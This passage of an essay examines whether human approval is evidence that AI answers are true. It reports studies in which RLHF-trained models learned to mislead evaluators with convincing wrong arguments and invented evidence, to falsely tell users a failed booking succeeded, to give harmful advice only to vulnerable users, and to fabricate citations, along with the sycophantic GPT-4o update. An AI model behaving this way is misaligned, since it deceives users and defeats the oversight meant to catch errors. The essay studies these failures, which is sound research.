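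The small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. This is overoptimisation, which means pushing a proxy score so far that the quality it stood for stops improving or declines. For picking the best of *n* answers, Gao and colleagues found that the large model's score followed

score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. (This β is different from the one in the RLHF formula.) Here α determines how fast the answers improve at first, and β how soon they start to get worse. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back where it began at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, *d*(α − β log *d*) fitted better. The researchers worked out the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then made accurate predictions for up to 60,000.

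Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping training early. At any given distance from that model, the answers were no better with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

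They also prove that when accuracy is mixed with independent noise and both follow bell curves, the true score must keep rising with the proxy score. The second row of the table above is an example. They therefore attribute most of the decline to training that produces answers unlike any the reward model has learned to judge. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it will keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

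These results give little direct evidence about accuracy, because the "true" score came from a reward model that imitated human approval. The experiment shows what happens to approval when a developer trains on an imperfect copy of it, as Meta apparently did with version 12 of its companion model. If people also approve of false answers, accuracy could start to fall while approval is still rising. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this gap between what people choose and what they actually want.

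The curve has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers newer methods that train the assistant directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the answers again improved and then got worse. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have aggravated it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 experiments as the closest earlier work, but notes that they produced no explicit formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. A developer would need that formula to decide how many judgments to buy.

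### Evaluators with three minutes

To study the gap between approval and accuracy, researchers need real people and questions with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models with RLHF and had people judge the models' answers to such questions before and after the training.

One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right. The other model wrote short programs, which were judged by ten students with Python experience. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of a model they were judging.

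The researchers used two reward models for the reading questions, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they gave a reward whenever the code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers judged correct |
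|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings, but people accepted more of the answers. The last column gives the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right. In the first setting, the evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward, so they hadn't become lazier.

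After training, the models produced more coherent arguments for wrong answers, with more convincing evidence, some of it selective or made up. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests the students wrote.

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers. Accuracy improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model had learned to choose the right option without learning to explain it, and its unconvincing arguments often left people unsure. A developer who compared the two kinds of training only by approval would probably have chosen the one that didn't improve accuracy.

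### A dispute over the cut-off stories

Other researchers have since questioned whether these results came from ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that when they tried to build on the experiment, their trained reading model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

They read the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The model being trained usually didn't have enough text to work out the right answer, and the reward model, which was given none of the passage, couldn't check it, so making a better argument was almost the only way to earn a higher score.

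Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with a reward model trained on general preferences. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had Llama 3.1 reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%, the level expected from guessing.

The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that cutting off long texts is common among developers with less computing power. They had hidden the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long source for every answer.

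Their second point is reasonable, because a rater who can't check an answer is in much the same position as that reward model. But the first is a weak defence of the result, because few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it can't answer, and the original paper didn't mention doing so.

The critique also has gaps, since Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage therefore explains most of the improvement in accuracy, while the newer model or the reasoning may explain why the original pattern disappeared. In the programming task, the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues think it unlikely that this explains most of the effect.

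Even so, the trained models' wrong answers fooled the human evaluators more often. The dispute is about how often normal training would produce such models, and it suggests that the risk is greatest where neither the model nor the grader has what it needs to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Users who are easy to influence

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' reactions can reward misleading answers. Carroll had already helped lead a study of this problem, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The study used simulated users because exposing real people to a chatbot trained this way would have raised ethical problems.

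The researchers started with a chatbot, a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated each conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what had happened, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In other settings it learned to support whatever users already wanted to do or believe, even when this harmed them.

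At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of one setting in which only 2% of users rewarded it and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to use background information in the conversation to distinguish the two groups, and gave harmful advice to the 2% and good advice to almost everyone else.

This would be very hard to see in an average. If a company checked a random sample of 1,000 conversations, about 20 would come from the vulnerable group. Even if the chatbot treated the user badly in all 20, the share of good answers would fall by only two percentage points, and the chatbot's approval rating would go up.

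Benchmarks didn't reveal the problem either. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, sometimes as three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Having an LLM judge remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped claiming false success and began talking users out of their trip instead.

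The simulation made the task easier in some ways. In the main experiment, descriptions of the vulnerable users suggested they were gullible, though Williams and colleagues report that the effect didn't depend on this. Nobody knows how many real users would reward such answers, or how clearly their messages would identify them. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

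### Made-up sources

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The test used 900 questions about American case law, scientific papers and medicine. For a third of the questions, no correct source existed. Across 12 versions of openly available models, the rate of made-up citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it.

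Naboulsi suspected that the models were learning to make their answers look well sourced because few graders check sources. Some of his results fit this explanation. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the raw ones, and asking for a longer answer didn't have the same effect. He also trained a simple preference model using only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources were real. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

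But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. Another, simpler explanation is that post-training teaches a model to do what people ask, so when they ask for sources it doesn't know, it invents some. He therefore answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven". To settle it, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether the number of invented sources changed.

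### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally tested the effect of giving users' approval more influence over a model with hundreds of millions of users. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing the update the following Monday. OpenAI explained the decision in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, in the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

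The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had combined several changes that looked useful on their own, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first report, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

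Adding a reward can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest answer wins by 1 point on the main reward but loses by 2 points on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. The flattering answer leads whenever thumbs ratings count for more than a third of the total, even though neither reward has changed. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

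The model met both of the usual standards. OpenAI ran it on a wide range of fixed tests, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. None of the tests that could have held up the release measured sycophancy.

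OpenAI had to decide whether to trust the testers or the numbers, and it launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B tests were also weaker evidence than they looked, because they relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the update had been trained to earn. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings by flattering people would probably do well in those tests.

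OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. User feedback, which had helped cause the problem, also helped OpenAI notice it. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Neither report quantifies how much more sycophantic the model had become or states whether it made more factual errors. The episode is strong evidence that a model can pass benchmarks and user tests and still be bad enough for its maker to withdraw it. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, although a model that confirms whatever an upset person believes will sometimes confirm false beliefs.

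OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would make tests for sycophancy part of its release process.
- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, even if A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to its testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
- It would rely more on users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback, and give them more control over ChatGPT's personality.

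The clearest later change visible from outside is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to agree less readily, which shows that it was willing to give up some approval. But outsiders can't tell from this whether a few testers' doubts would now lead OpenAI to hold back a model that users liked.

### When approval makes answers more accurate

Training for approval can also make a model more accurate, as it did in the rerun by Chandna and colleagues. Their reward model had learned from people's general preferences, not from an answer key for the reading test, yet it raised accuracy by 23 percentage points once it could compare each argument with the passage. People's preferences evidently favored correct, well-supported answers often enough for the reward model to learn to favor them too.

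The model being trained also needed access to the passage. Training can only favour accuracy if some answers are more accurate than others for a reason the model can learn. If all the answers are guesses, the correct ones have nothing else in common, and training will reinforce whatever else the grader rewards.

The amount of training matters too. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the answers got better before they got worse, so a developer who stops near the peak keeps the benefit. The peak is hard to find because the reward model's score keeps rising after it. An independent check on a sample of answers can show when quality stops rising with the score, provided that the checkers can recognise the errors.

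Developers can also push the peak further away by collecting fresh judgments and retraining the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplified assumptions, splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds would add β*d* log *k* to the final score, or about 1.4 × β*d* for four rounds. This works because people judge the new kinds of answers that training has produced. It can't correct mistakes that those people miss, so it would help if the reward model wrongly favours very long answers, but not if raters can't tell that a medical answer is false.

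Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the earlier example, where agreement scored one point too high, a one-point penalty would hold agreement at 20% instead of letting it rise to 40%. They haven't tried this in training, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To use it, a developer would need to detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' claims are false. If the woman with the headache says she is sure it's only a migraine, her approval of an answer can't show whether she is right, so someone would have to find out from a neurologist or another source that doesn't depend on what she likes to hear.

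## When is human approval evidence that an answer is true?

When a woman approves of a comforting answer about her headache, her approval is weak evidence that the answer is true, because she would probably like it just as much if it were false. Approval is much better evidence when it comes from someone who looked up a treaty's date before voting for the answer that gives it. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on who votes and what that person was able to check. But some defenders of voting write as if an answer were correct because people prefer it. If that were so, a neurologist could never show that a vote was mistaken.

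### Approval as a definition

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. One can also ask whether people vote for an answer because it is true, or whether it is true because they vote for it.

Philosophers call a property response-dependent if things have it because suitable people would respond to them in a certain way under suitable conditions. Being funny is a plausible example, since a joke that would never make anyone laugh isn't funny. Whether a travel post about Hawaii is engaging also seems to depend on how readers would respond to it.

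Even then, the definition requires suitable people and conditions, and a real vote may lack both. Someone who skims two posts and picks the one with more headings might have preferred the other if she had read them properly. Her vote is still only evidence of her considered reaction, though no expert knows that reaction better than she does.

Facts don't depend on responses in this way, since no vote can change the result of a sum.

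If approval defined correctness, correctness would also change whenever voters' expectations changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Both newcomers and people who had been voting for months became harsher. The voters were judging new answers to new questions, but the rise remained when the researchers accounted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. If approval made answers correct, these unchanged models would have been giving fewer correct answers every month.

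The voters may have come to expect more, or learned to notice flaws they used to miss, and we can't tell which from the votes. If they were noticing more flaws, their approval became better evidence of accuracy even as they gave it less often. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so people's comparisons held steady while their idea of a bad answer shifted.

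A more careful definition counts an answer as correct if people would endorse it after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. This works better for advice, since the woman would reject the long answer if she knew she had a bleed around the brain. The definition also leaves room for her values. Two patients with the same scan might reasonably disagree about whether to risk an operation or live with mild symptoms, and medical facts alone can't show that either chose wrongly.

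However, applying this definition requires knowing the facts already. Nobody can say what the woman would endorse with full information until they know whether she has a bleed, and her endorsement can't settle that. A developer also can't observe what she would endorse with full information. If she clicks thumbs-up before going to bed, the click records what she thinks before she has the facts.

Even people who believe strongly in votes tend to treat them as evidence. Latent Space's *In the Arena*, a podcast episode with two of Arena's leaders, describes style control as a way of "adjusting for human bias". A preference for long answers is a bias only if votes are meant to measure something other than what voters picked.

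### How much one approval should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the strength of approval as evidence. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is correct before anyone has judged it. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that people approve of, and *b* the share of wrong answers that they approve of. After one person approves, the chance that the answer is correct is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

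Suppose a chatbot gives 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and people approve of 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Of the 120 answers they approve of, 80 are correct, so approval raises the chance that an answer is correct from 50% to 67%. Then the developer trains the chatbot for approval, and it learns to make its mistakes more convincing. People still approve of 80% of the correct answers, but they now approve of 70% of the wrong ones. Of the 150 answers they approve of, 80 are correct, so approval raises the chance from 50% to only 53%.

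The developer would see the overall approval rate rise from 60% to 75% and might be pleased. But the chatbot would be no more accurate, and each approval would be much weaker evidence that an answer is true. The assumed change isn't extreme, since in one of the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

| Situation | Approve if correct | Approve if wrong | Chance correct after approval | Chance correct after disapproval |
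|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training for approval | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| After training for approval | 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |
| Readers who check a source | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| A comforting mistake | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

All four rows start from a 50% chance that the answer is correct, and the figures are illustrative except in the two worked examples. Approval is useful evidence when people approve of correct answers much more often than wrong ones. If they approved of 95% of both, the chatbot would have a high approval rating, but a thumbs-up would be no evidence that an answer was right.

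Approval can be evidence against an answer when the truth is frightening and the mistake is comforting. If 60% of people with dangerous headaches approve of being told to wait and only 40% approve of being sent to hospital, a thumbs-up from one of them makes it less likely that the advice was right. Such cases are easy to miss in an average, because approval may be good evidence about most questions and misleading about a few.

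### What a jury of voters can do

Several people's approval can be much stronger evidence than one person's. Before the training in the example, approval was twice as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one. If three people approve and their mistakes are unrelated, the odds that the answer is correct rise from even to eight to one (2 × 2 × 2), a chance of 89%.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the general case in 1785 with his jury theorem, which concerns a group choosing between two options by majority vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that everyone has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that one person being right doesn't make another more likely to be right. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the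 group grows. The theorem also assumes that one option is correct independently of the vote, so anyone who cites the wisdom of crowds to defend votes is treating approval as evidence of correctness.

With 101 voters, the majority is right when at least 51 of them are. If each has a chance *p* of being right, this happens with probability

Σ C(101, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*), for *k* from 51 to 101

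where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 101. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. At 45%, it is right only about 16% of the time, so the group does far worse than any one of its members.

Pooling votes works because random mistakes mostly cancel out. One voter misreads the question, another clicks the wrong button, and their errors favour different answers. In a large group, the share of correct votes settles near each person's chance of being right, so the majority picks the correct answer even if each person leans only slightly towards it. A bias that everyone shares doesn't cancel out, so if they all lean slightly towards longer answers, the majority picks the longer answer.

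Even with secret ballots, people can make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this can happen to people who never influence each other, because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same habits of thought. When 101 people compare two chatbot answers, they all read the same two texts, so a persuasive falsehood can mislead many of them at once, much as a convincing liar can mislead a jury.

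Suppose that each voter is right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions, and only 30% of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer is especially persuasive. Each voter is then right 62% of the time overall. A majority of 101 voters is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the deceptive ones, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding more voters wouldn't improve that figure. If the voters had the same 62% accuracy but their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 99% of the time.

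But 80% is still better than 62%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a jury theorem with more realistic assumptions, under which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". They add that this result restores the importance of education and deliberation, which seem unnecessary if a crowd will always find the truth. Similarly, a developer may gain more from teaching voters to recognise deceptive answers than from recruiting extra voters.

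### One voter per question

Even on a leaderboard with millions of votes, almost none of the voters judge the same thing. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses 135,634 votes that Arena released from the spring and summer of 2025, and notes that for each prompt the data contain the result for only one pair of models. If the woman with the headache votes for the long answer, there is no larger group reading the same two answers who could outvote her.

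The leaderboard instead ranks models by combining single votes on different questions. With enough votes, the ranking can show which model is right more often, but accuracy may affect it surprisingly little.

Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. On 24% of questions only A is right, and on 14% only B is. Suppose also that voters choose the right answer 60% of the time when there is just one, and otherwise choose at random. A's share of the votes is then

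0.24 × 0.6 + 0.14 × 0.4 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.51

That is a lead of about seven rating points. Even if voters recognised the correct answer whenever only one model gave it, A would get just 55% of the votes, a lead of about 35 points. LMSYS estimated that, before style control, making answers one standard deviation longer added about 43 points. So even with very many votes, a site could correctly measure which model voters prefer and still rank the less accurate one higher.

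### How a novice can judge experts

For votes to track accuracy, people need some way to tell which answer is right, even on subjects they don't know well. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could justifiably trust one of two experts who disagree. He traced the problem to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether an ordinary person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

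Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

- the arguments each expert gives
- whether other experts agree
- credentials and other experts' assessments
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record of being right

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. This makes the comparison fairer, since voters can't favor a model because its maker is famous, but it also hides each model's record and reputation. Unless voters look something up, they can judge the answers only by the arguments and what they already know.

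Novices have trouble using arguments to judge an answer. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth only people with the relevant expertise can judge, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check. For most people, it is an esoteric statement that a sudden, severe headache can mean a bleed, but the woman can see for herself whether the long answer ignored her stiff neck.

If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, Goldman thinks a novice also has some reason to trust the first, even without being able to judge the objections. But two chatbot answers on a voting site usually don't respond to each other, so the voter doesn't learn which one could be defended against objections.

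Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing much. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that an expert's manner is least trustworthy where people can make good money from seeming expert. Training for approval similarly rewards a model for sounding well informed, whether or not it is. A chatbot can also easily sound fluent about any subject.

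*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* says a novice can try to choose between conflicting experts by working out the answer or by working out who is more reliable. It calls working out the answer extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. Yet voters on Arena mostly have to judge the answers this way, since they don't know which models wrote them.

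Outside voting sites, a user might ask several chatbots and see whether they agree. Goldman warns against relying only on the number who agree. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he does, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion, and a rumour doesn't become more credible because a fourth person repeats it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that isn't true in general. For example, followers may have chosen their leader carefully, in which case their agreement is some evidence that the leader is reliable.

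Chatbots may resemble the guru's followers more than independent experts. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 replies compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity in meaning between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the models may have learned from similar data or from each other's output. The requests had no single right answer, so the results don't show how often chatbots share factual errors, but they do give users a reason not to count agreement among three chatbots as three independent opinions.

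### When checking is easier than producing

A common reply is that voters don't need to be experts, because it is often easier to check an answer than to produce one. Solving 4*x*³ − 9*x* − 14 = 0 takes a method or a good guess, but checking that 2 is a solution takes only multiplication and subtraction. People can judge a crossword answer they could never have found, and a programmer can run code that would have taken days to write.

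When checking an answer is easier than producing it, approval can be good evidence even from someone who knows less than the model. For some questions, though, checking is harder. A chatbot can write thirty claims about headaches in a few seconds, but a specialist needs an afternoon to check them all. It can invent a source as quickly as it can name a real one, while the reader has to look for the source to find out whether it exists. A woman with a headache has no easy way to check whether she has a bleed, because the decisive test is a scan, and she needs the right advice before she will get one.

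Checks can also be one-sided, revealing errors without being able to prove an answer correct. If a program crashes, something is wrong with it, but if it works on three examples, it may still fail on a fourth. Training can therefore teach a model to pass the simple checks people usually make, even when its answers are wrong.

Even an easy check helps only if someone makes it. In an example from Surge AI, a voter compared two answers about when Dorothy says a line in *The Wizard of Oz*. The voter preferred the one that wrongly placed the line at her first sight of the Emerald City over the one that correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. Anyone with the film could have checked. A vote cast after checking would have been strong evidence about which answer was right, but a vote doesn't show whether the voter checked.

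Some claims become easier to check later. Few people can calculate when the next eclipse will happen, but anyone can look at the sky on the predicted day. By waiting to see whether predictions come true, a novice can build the record of an expert's successes that Goldman lists as evidence, and use it to decide whom to trust on questions that need an answer sooner. People who vote on an answer immediately after reading it rarely have such a record to use.

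### What disagreement can mean

Two people who disagree about the date of a treaty can't both be right, but two people who disagree about which birthday poem is more touching may be. A 60 to 40 vote looks the same in both cases, but a date isn't 60% correct because 60% of people chose it.

To study disagreement about open-ended requests, Jiang and colleagues collected judgments from 25 people on each item, whereas existing datasets typically have about three. For each of 50 prompts, people rated 15 answers and compared ten pairs of answers, which gave 31,250 judgments. Raters often disagreed sharply, and for some pairs they were split almost evenly across every option, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other.

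A researcher can tell a close contest from a clear win with 25 judgments, but not with one. If 13 people would choose answer A and 12 would choose B, one of them chosen at random will pick A 52% of the time. A dataset with one vote per pair records that person's choice as the result.

Jiang and colleagues also compared people's average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. The scores matched people's ratings less well where the raters disagreed or the answers were about equally good. Part of the drop is probably unavoidable, because small random errors in either set of ratings can change the order of answers that are close in quality, which would lower the correlation even for a good judge. But automatic scores are still least dependable for close decisions, where a developer might most want help.

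Training can turn a mild preference into a near-total one. Suppose 60% of people prefer poem A to poem B, and a chatbot starts out writing each equally often. A reward model that matches these votes gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Under the RLHF formula with β at 0.1, training then multiplies A's odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the chatbot writes A 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer B almost never get it, although nobody made a mistake. This may be one reason chatbots' answers are so alike, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test it.

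Averages can also hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 60% of voters belong to a group in which 70% prefer model A, and 80% of the remaining voters prefer model B. A's total share is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%. The leaderboard would show a tie, even though the two groups clearly prefer different models.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds that preferences in Arena's votes vary between prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, the four most common languages in its data. A maximal lottery, the voting method in its title, chooses among candidates at random, with probabilities set so that no rival would win more than half of the votes against it on average. Suppose voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A by equal margins. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same rating, which implies that voters have no preference between them. The lottery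 would give each a one-in-three chance of being chosen without implying this.

A fairer method of combining preferences is useful when people want different things, but it can't make votes a reliable way to settle a factual question. If most Polish speakers prefer one date for a treaty and most English speakers prefer another, the solution is to look the date up.

### Lay judgment and its critics

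Arena's founders have defended asking the public, both on principle and for its low cost. According to ZDNet Korea's summary of Hind's study, co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos has argued that the world is turning against the idea of experts as the final judges of everything, and that people can have valuable opinions without a doctorate. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a podcast episode from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the founders discuss why tests written only by experts are "no longer enough" and why subjective data matter.

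Experts can't speak for users about everything. A cardiologist knows more than a patient about heart disease but not about whether the patient understood the explanation. A programmer who has worked on a project for years may judge an answer about it better than a computer science professor could. But a user's opinion can be valuable without being reliable on every question. Someone who rejects experts as final judges can still want a neurologist to check an answer about headaches.

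*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), criticises the use of preferences as the target for AI systems. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value and why they value it, and that a theory of how to satisfy preferences can't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that are agreed on by the people it affects.

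We already judge doctors roughly this way. A doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics for a virus may have done the job well even if the patient is furious. Human approval remains important in this proposal because people have to accept the standards, but their reactions to individual answers don't create new ones. The proposal leaves difficult questions about who negotiates the standards and what happens if they can't agree. Somebody still has to decide whether a particular answer meets the standard, which for a medical answer includes finding out whether it is true.

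Other critics object to the votes themselves. Surge AI compares Arena to a medical system that picks doctors by asking internet users whom they liked after two seconds of listening. Hind argues that voting sites became popular because of a desire to capture attention inside and outside the AI community. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models do long tasks with serious consequences.

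Landgrebe and Smith base this conclusion on findings from *The Leaderboard Illusion* about private testing and unequal access to data. Those findings raise doubts about the competition's fairness, but they don't show what makes people vote for an answer. The experiments with assertive wording and planted errors support the criticism much better. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that human-like general intelligence in machines is impossible, and they need to discredit rising scores to defend that much larger claim.

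Good explanations and confident bluffs both persuade people. In RSI Arena, people preferred the model with the better benchmark results in about three pairs out of four, which suggests that their votes reflect ability and not only bluffing. The critics' case is strongest for questions where voters cannot tell a bluff from a good explanation.

### Who approved the answer key?

People write answer keys, which is a problem for anyone who trusts keys but doubts votes. The three doctors who prepared the scenarios for the British medical trial revised them until they all agreed on what the patient should do, which looks a lot like a vote with three voters. The usual reason given for trusting these doctors is that they have medical degrees, but other doctors awarded those degrees, and Goldman himself treats credentials as a kind of agreement among experts. Checking the judges always seems to require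 more judges, so an answer key may be only the approval of a smaller and more confident group.

The objection is correct about where keys come from, but that doesn't make all approval equally good evidence. Suppose a neurologist would approve of 95% of correct answers about headaches and 10% of wrong ones. If an answer had an even chance of being correct, this neurologist's approval would raise that chance to 90%, compared with 67% for the ordinary voter in the earlier example. The figures are invented, but there is little doubt that approval from more knowledgeable people is better evidence, since Wu and Aji's educated raters penalised serious errors about four times as heavily as their crowdworkers did.

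Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that jurors judge independently, and experts in the same field don't fully do so. Doctors who learned from the same textbooks may share an outdated belief, so a panel of ten may be little better than a panel of three. Expertise also rarely extends beyond its subject. For example, a neurologist's approval of an answer about bond prices is no better evidence than a layperson's.

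Time also helps, because it lets people use what they know, look things up and reconsider a first impression, though it doesn't by itself give them knowledge they lack. The doctors in the trial could revise their scenarios, but a voter usually can't withdraw a vote a week later.

When someone gives reasons for a judgment, other people can check it without trusting that person. A stranger can go through a mathematician's written proof line by line. A doctor can explain that a headache is an emergency because it reached full strength within seconds, and another doctor can compare that claim with patients' records and scans. People still have to do the checking, but the result of a scan doesn't depend on what anyone would prefer to see. A preference vote comes without reasons, so a reader who disagrees with it has no reasoning to check.

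Stating the reasons for a judgment also lets people correct it in public. When Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath, it changed the answer key and regraded the models. The old answers had been wrong even while Epoch AI approved of them. Since a key can be wrong, matching it doesn't make an answer true, and neither does winning a vote. A key is evidence, as approval is, and people can make that evidence stronger by finding mistakes in the key.

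An answer key deserves no more trust than a vote if a few people wrote it in a hurry, kept their reasons secret and never replied to complaints. Votes could become better evidence if sites asked some voters to explain their choices, let them look up the facts, and showed the same pair of answers to several people. If the woman had written that she chose the long answer because migraines run in her family, a doctor reading her explanation could have told her why that didn't rule out a bleed.

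## What other ways are there to judge an answer?

A doctor who reads the woman's reasons for her vote can correct her, but doctors will review few votes. Developers and researchers have tried other ways to judge answers better. A program can check the answer, experts can write down beforehand what a good one must contain, or professionals can compare it with a colleague's work. A judge can also wait to see what happens to the person who follows the advice, or get help from another AI system. People's opinions affect all five methods, though at different points.

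### Letting a program check

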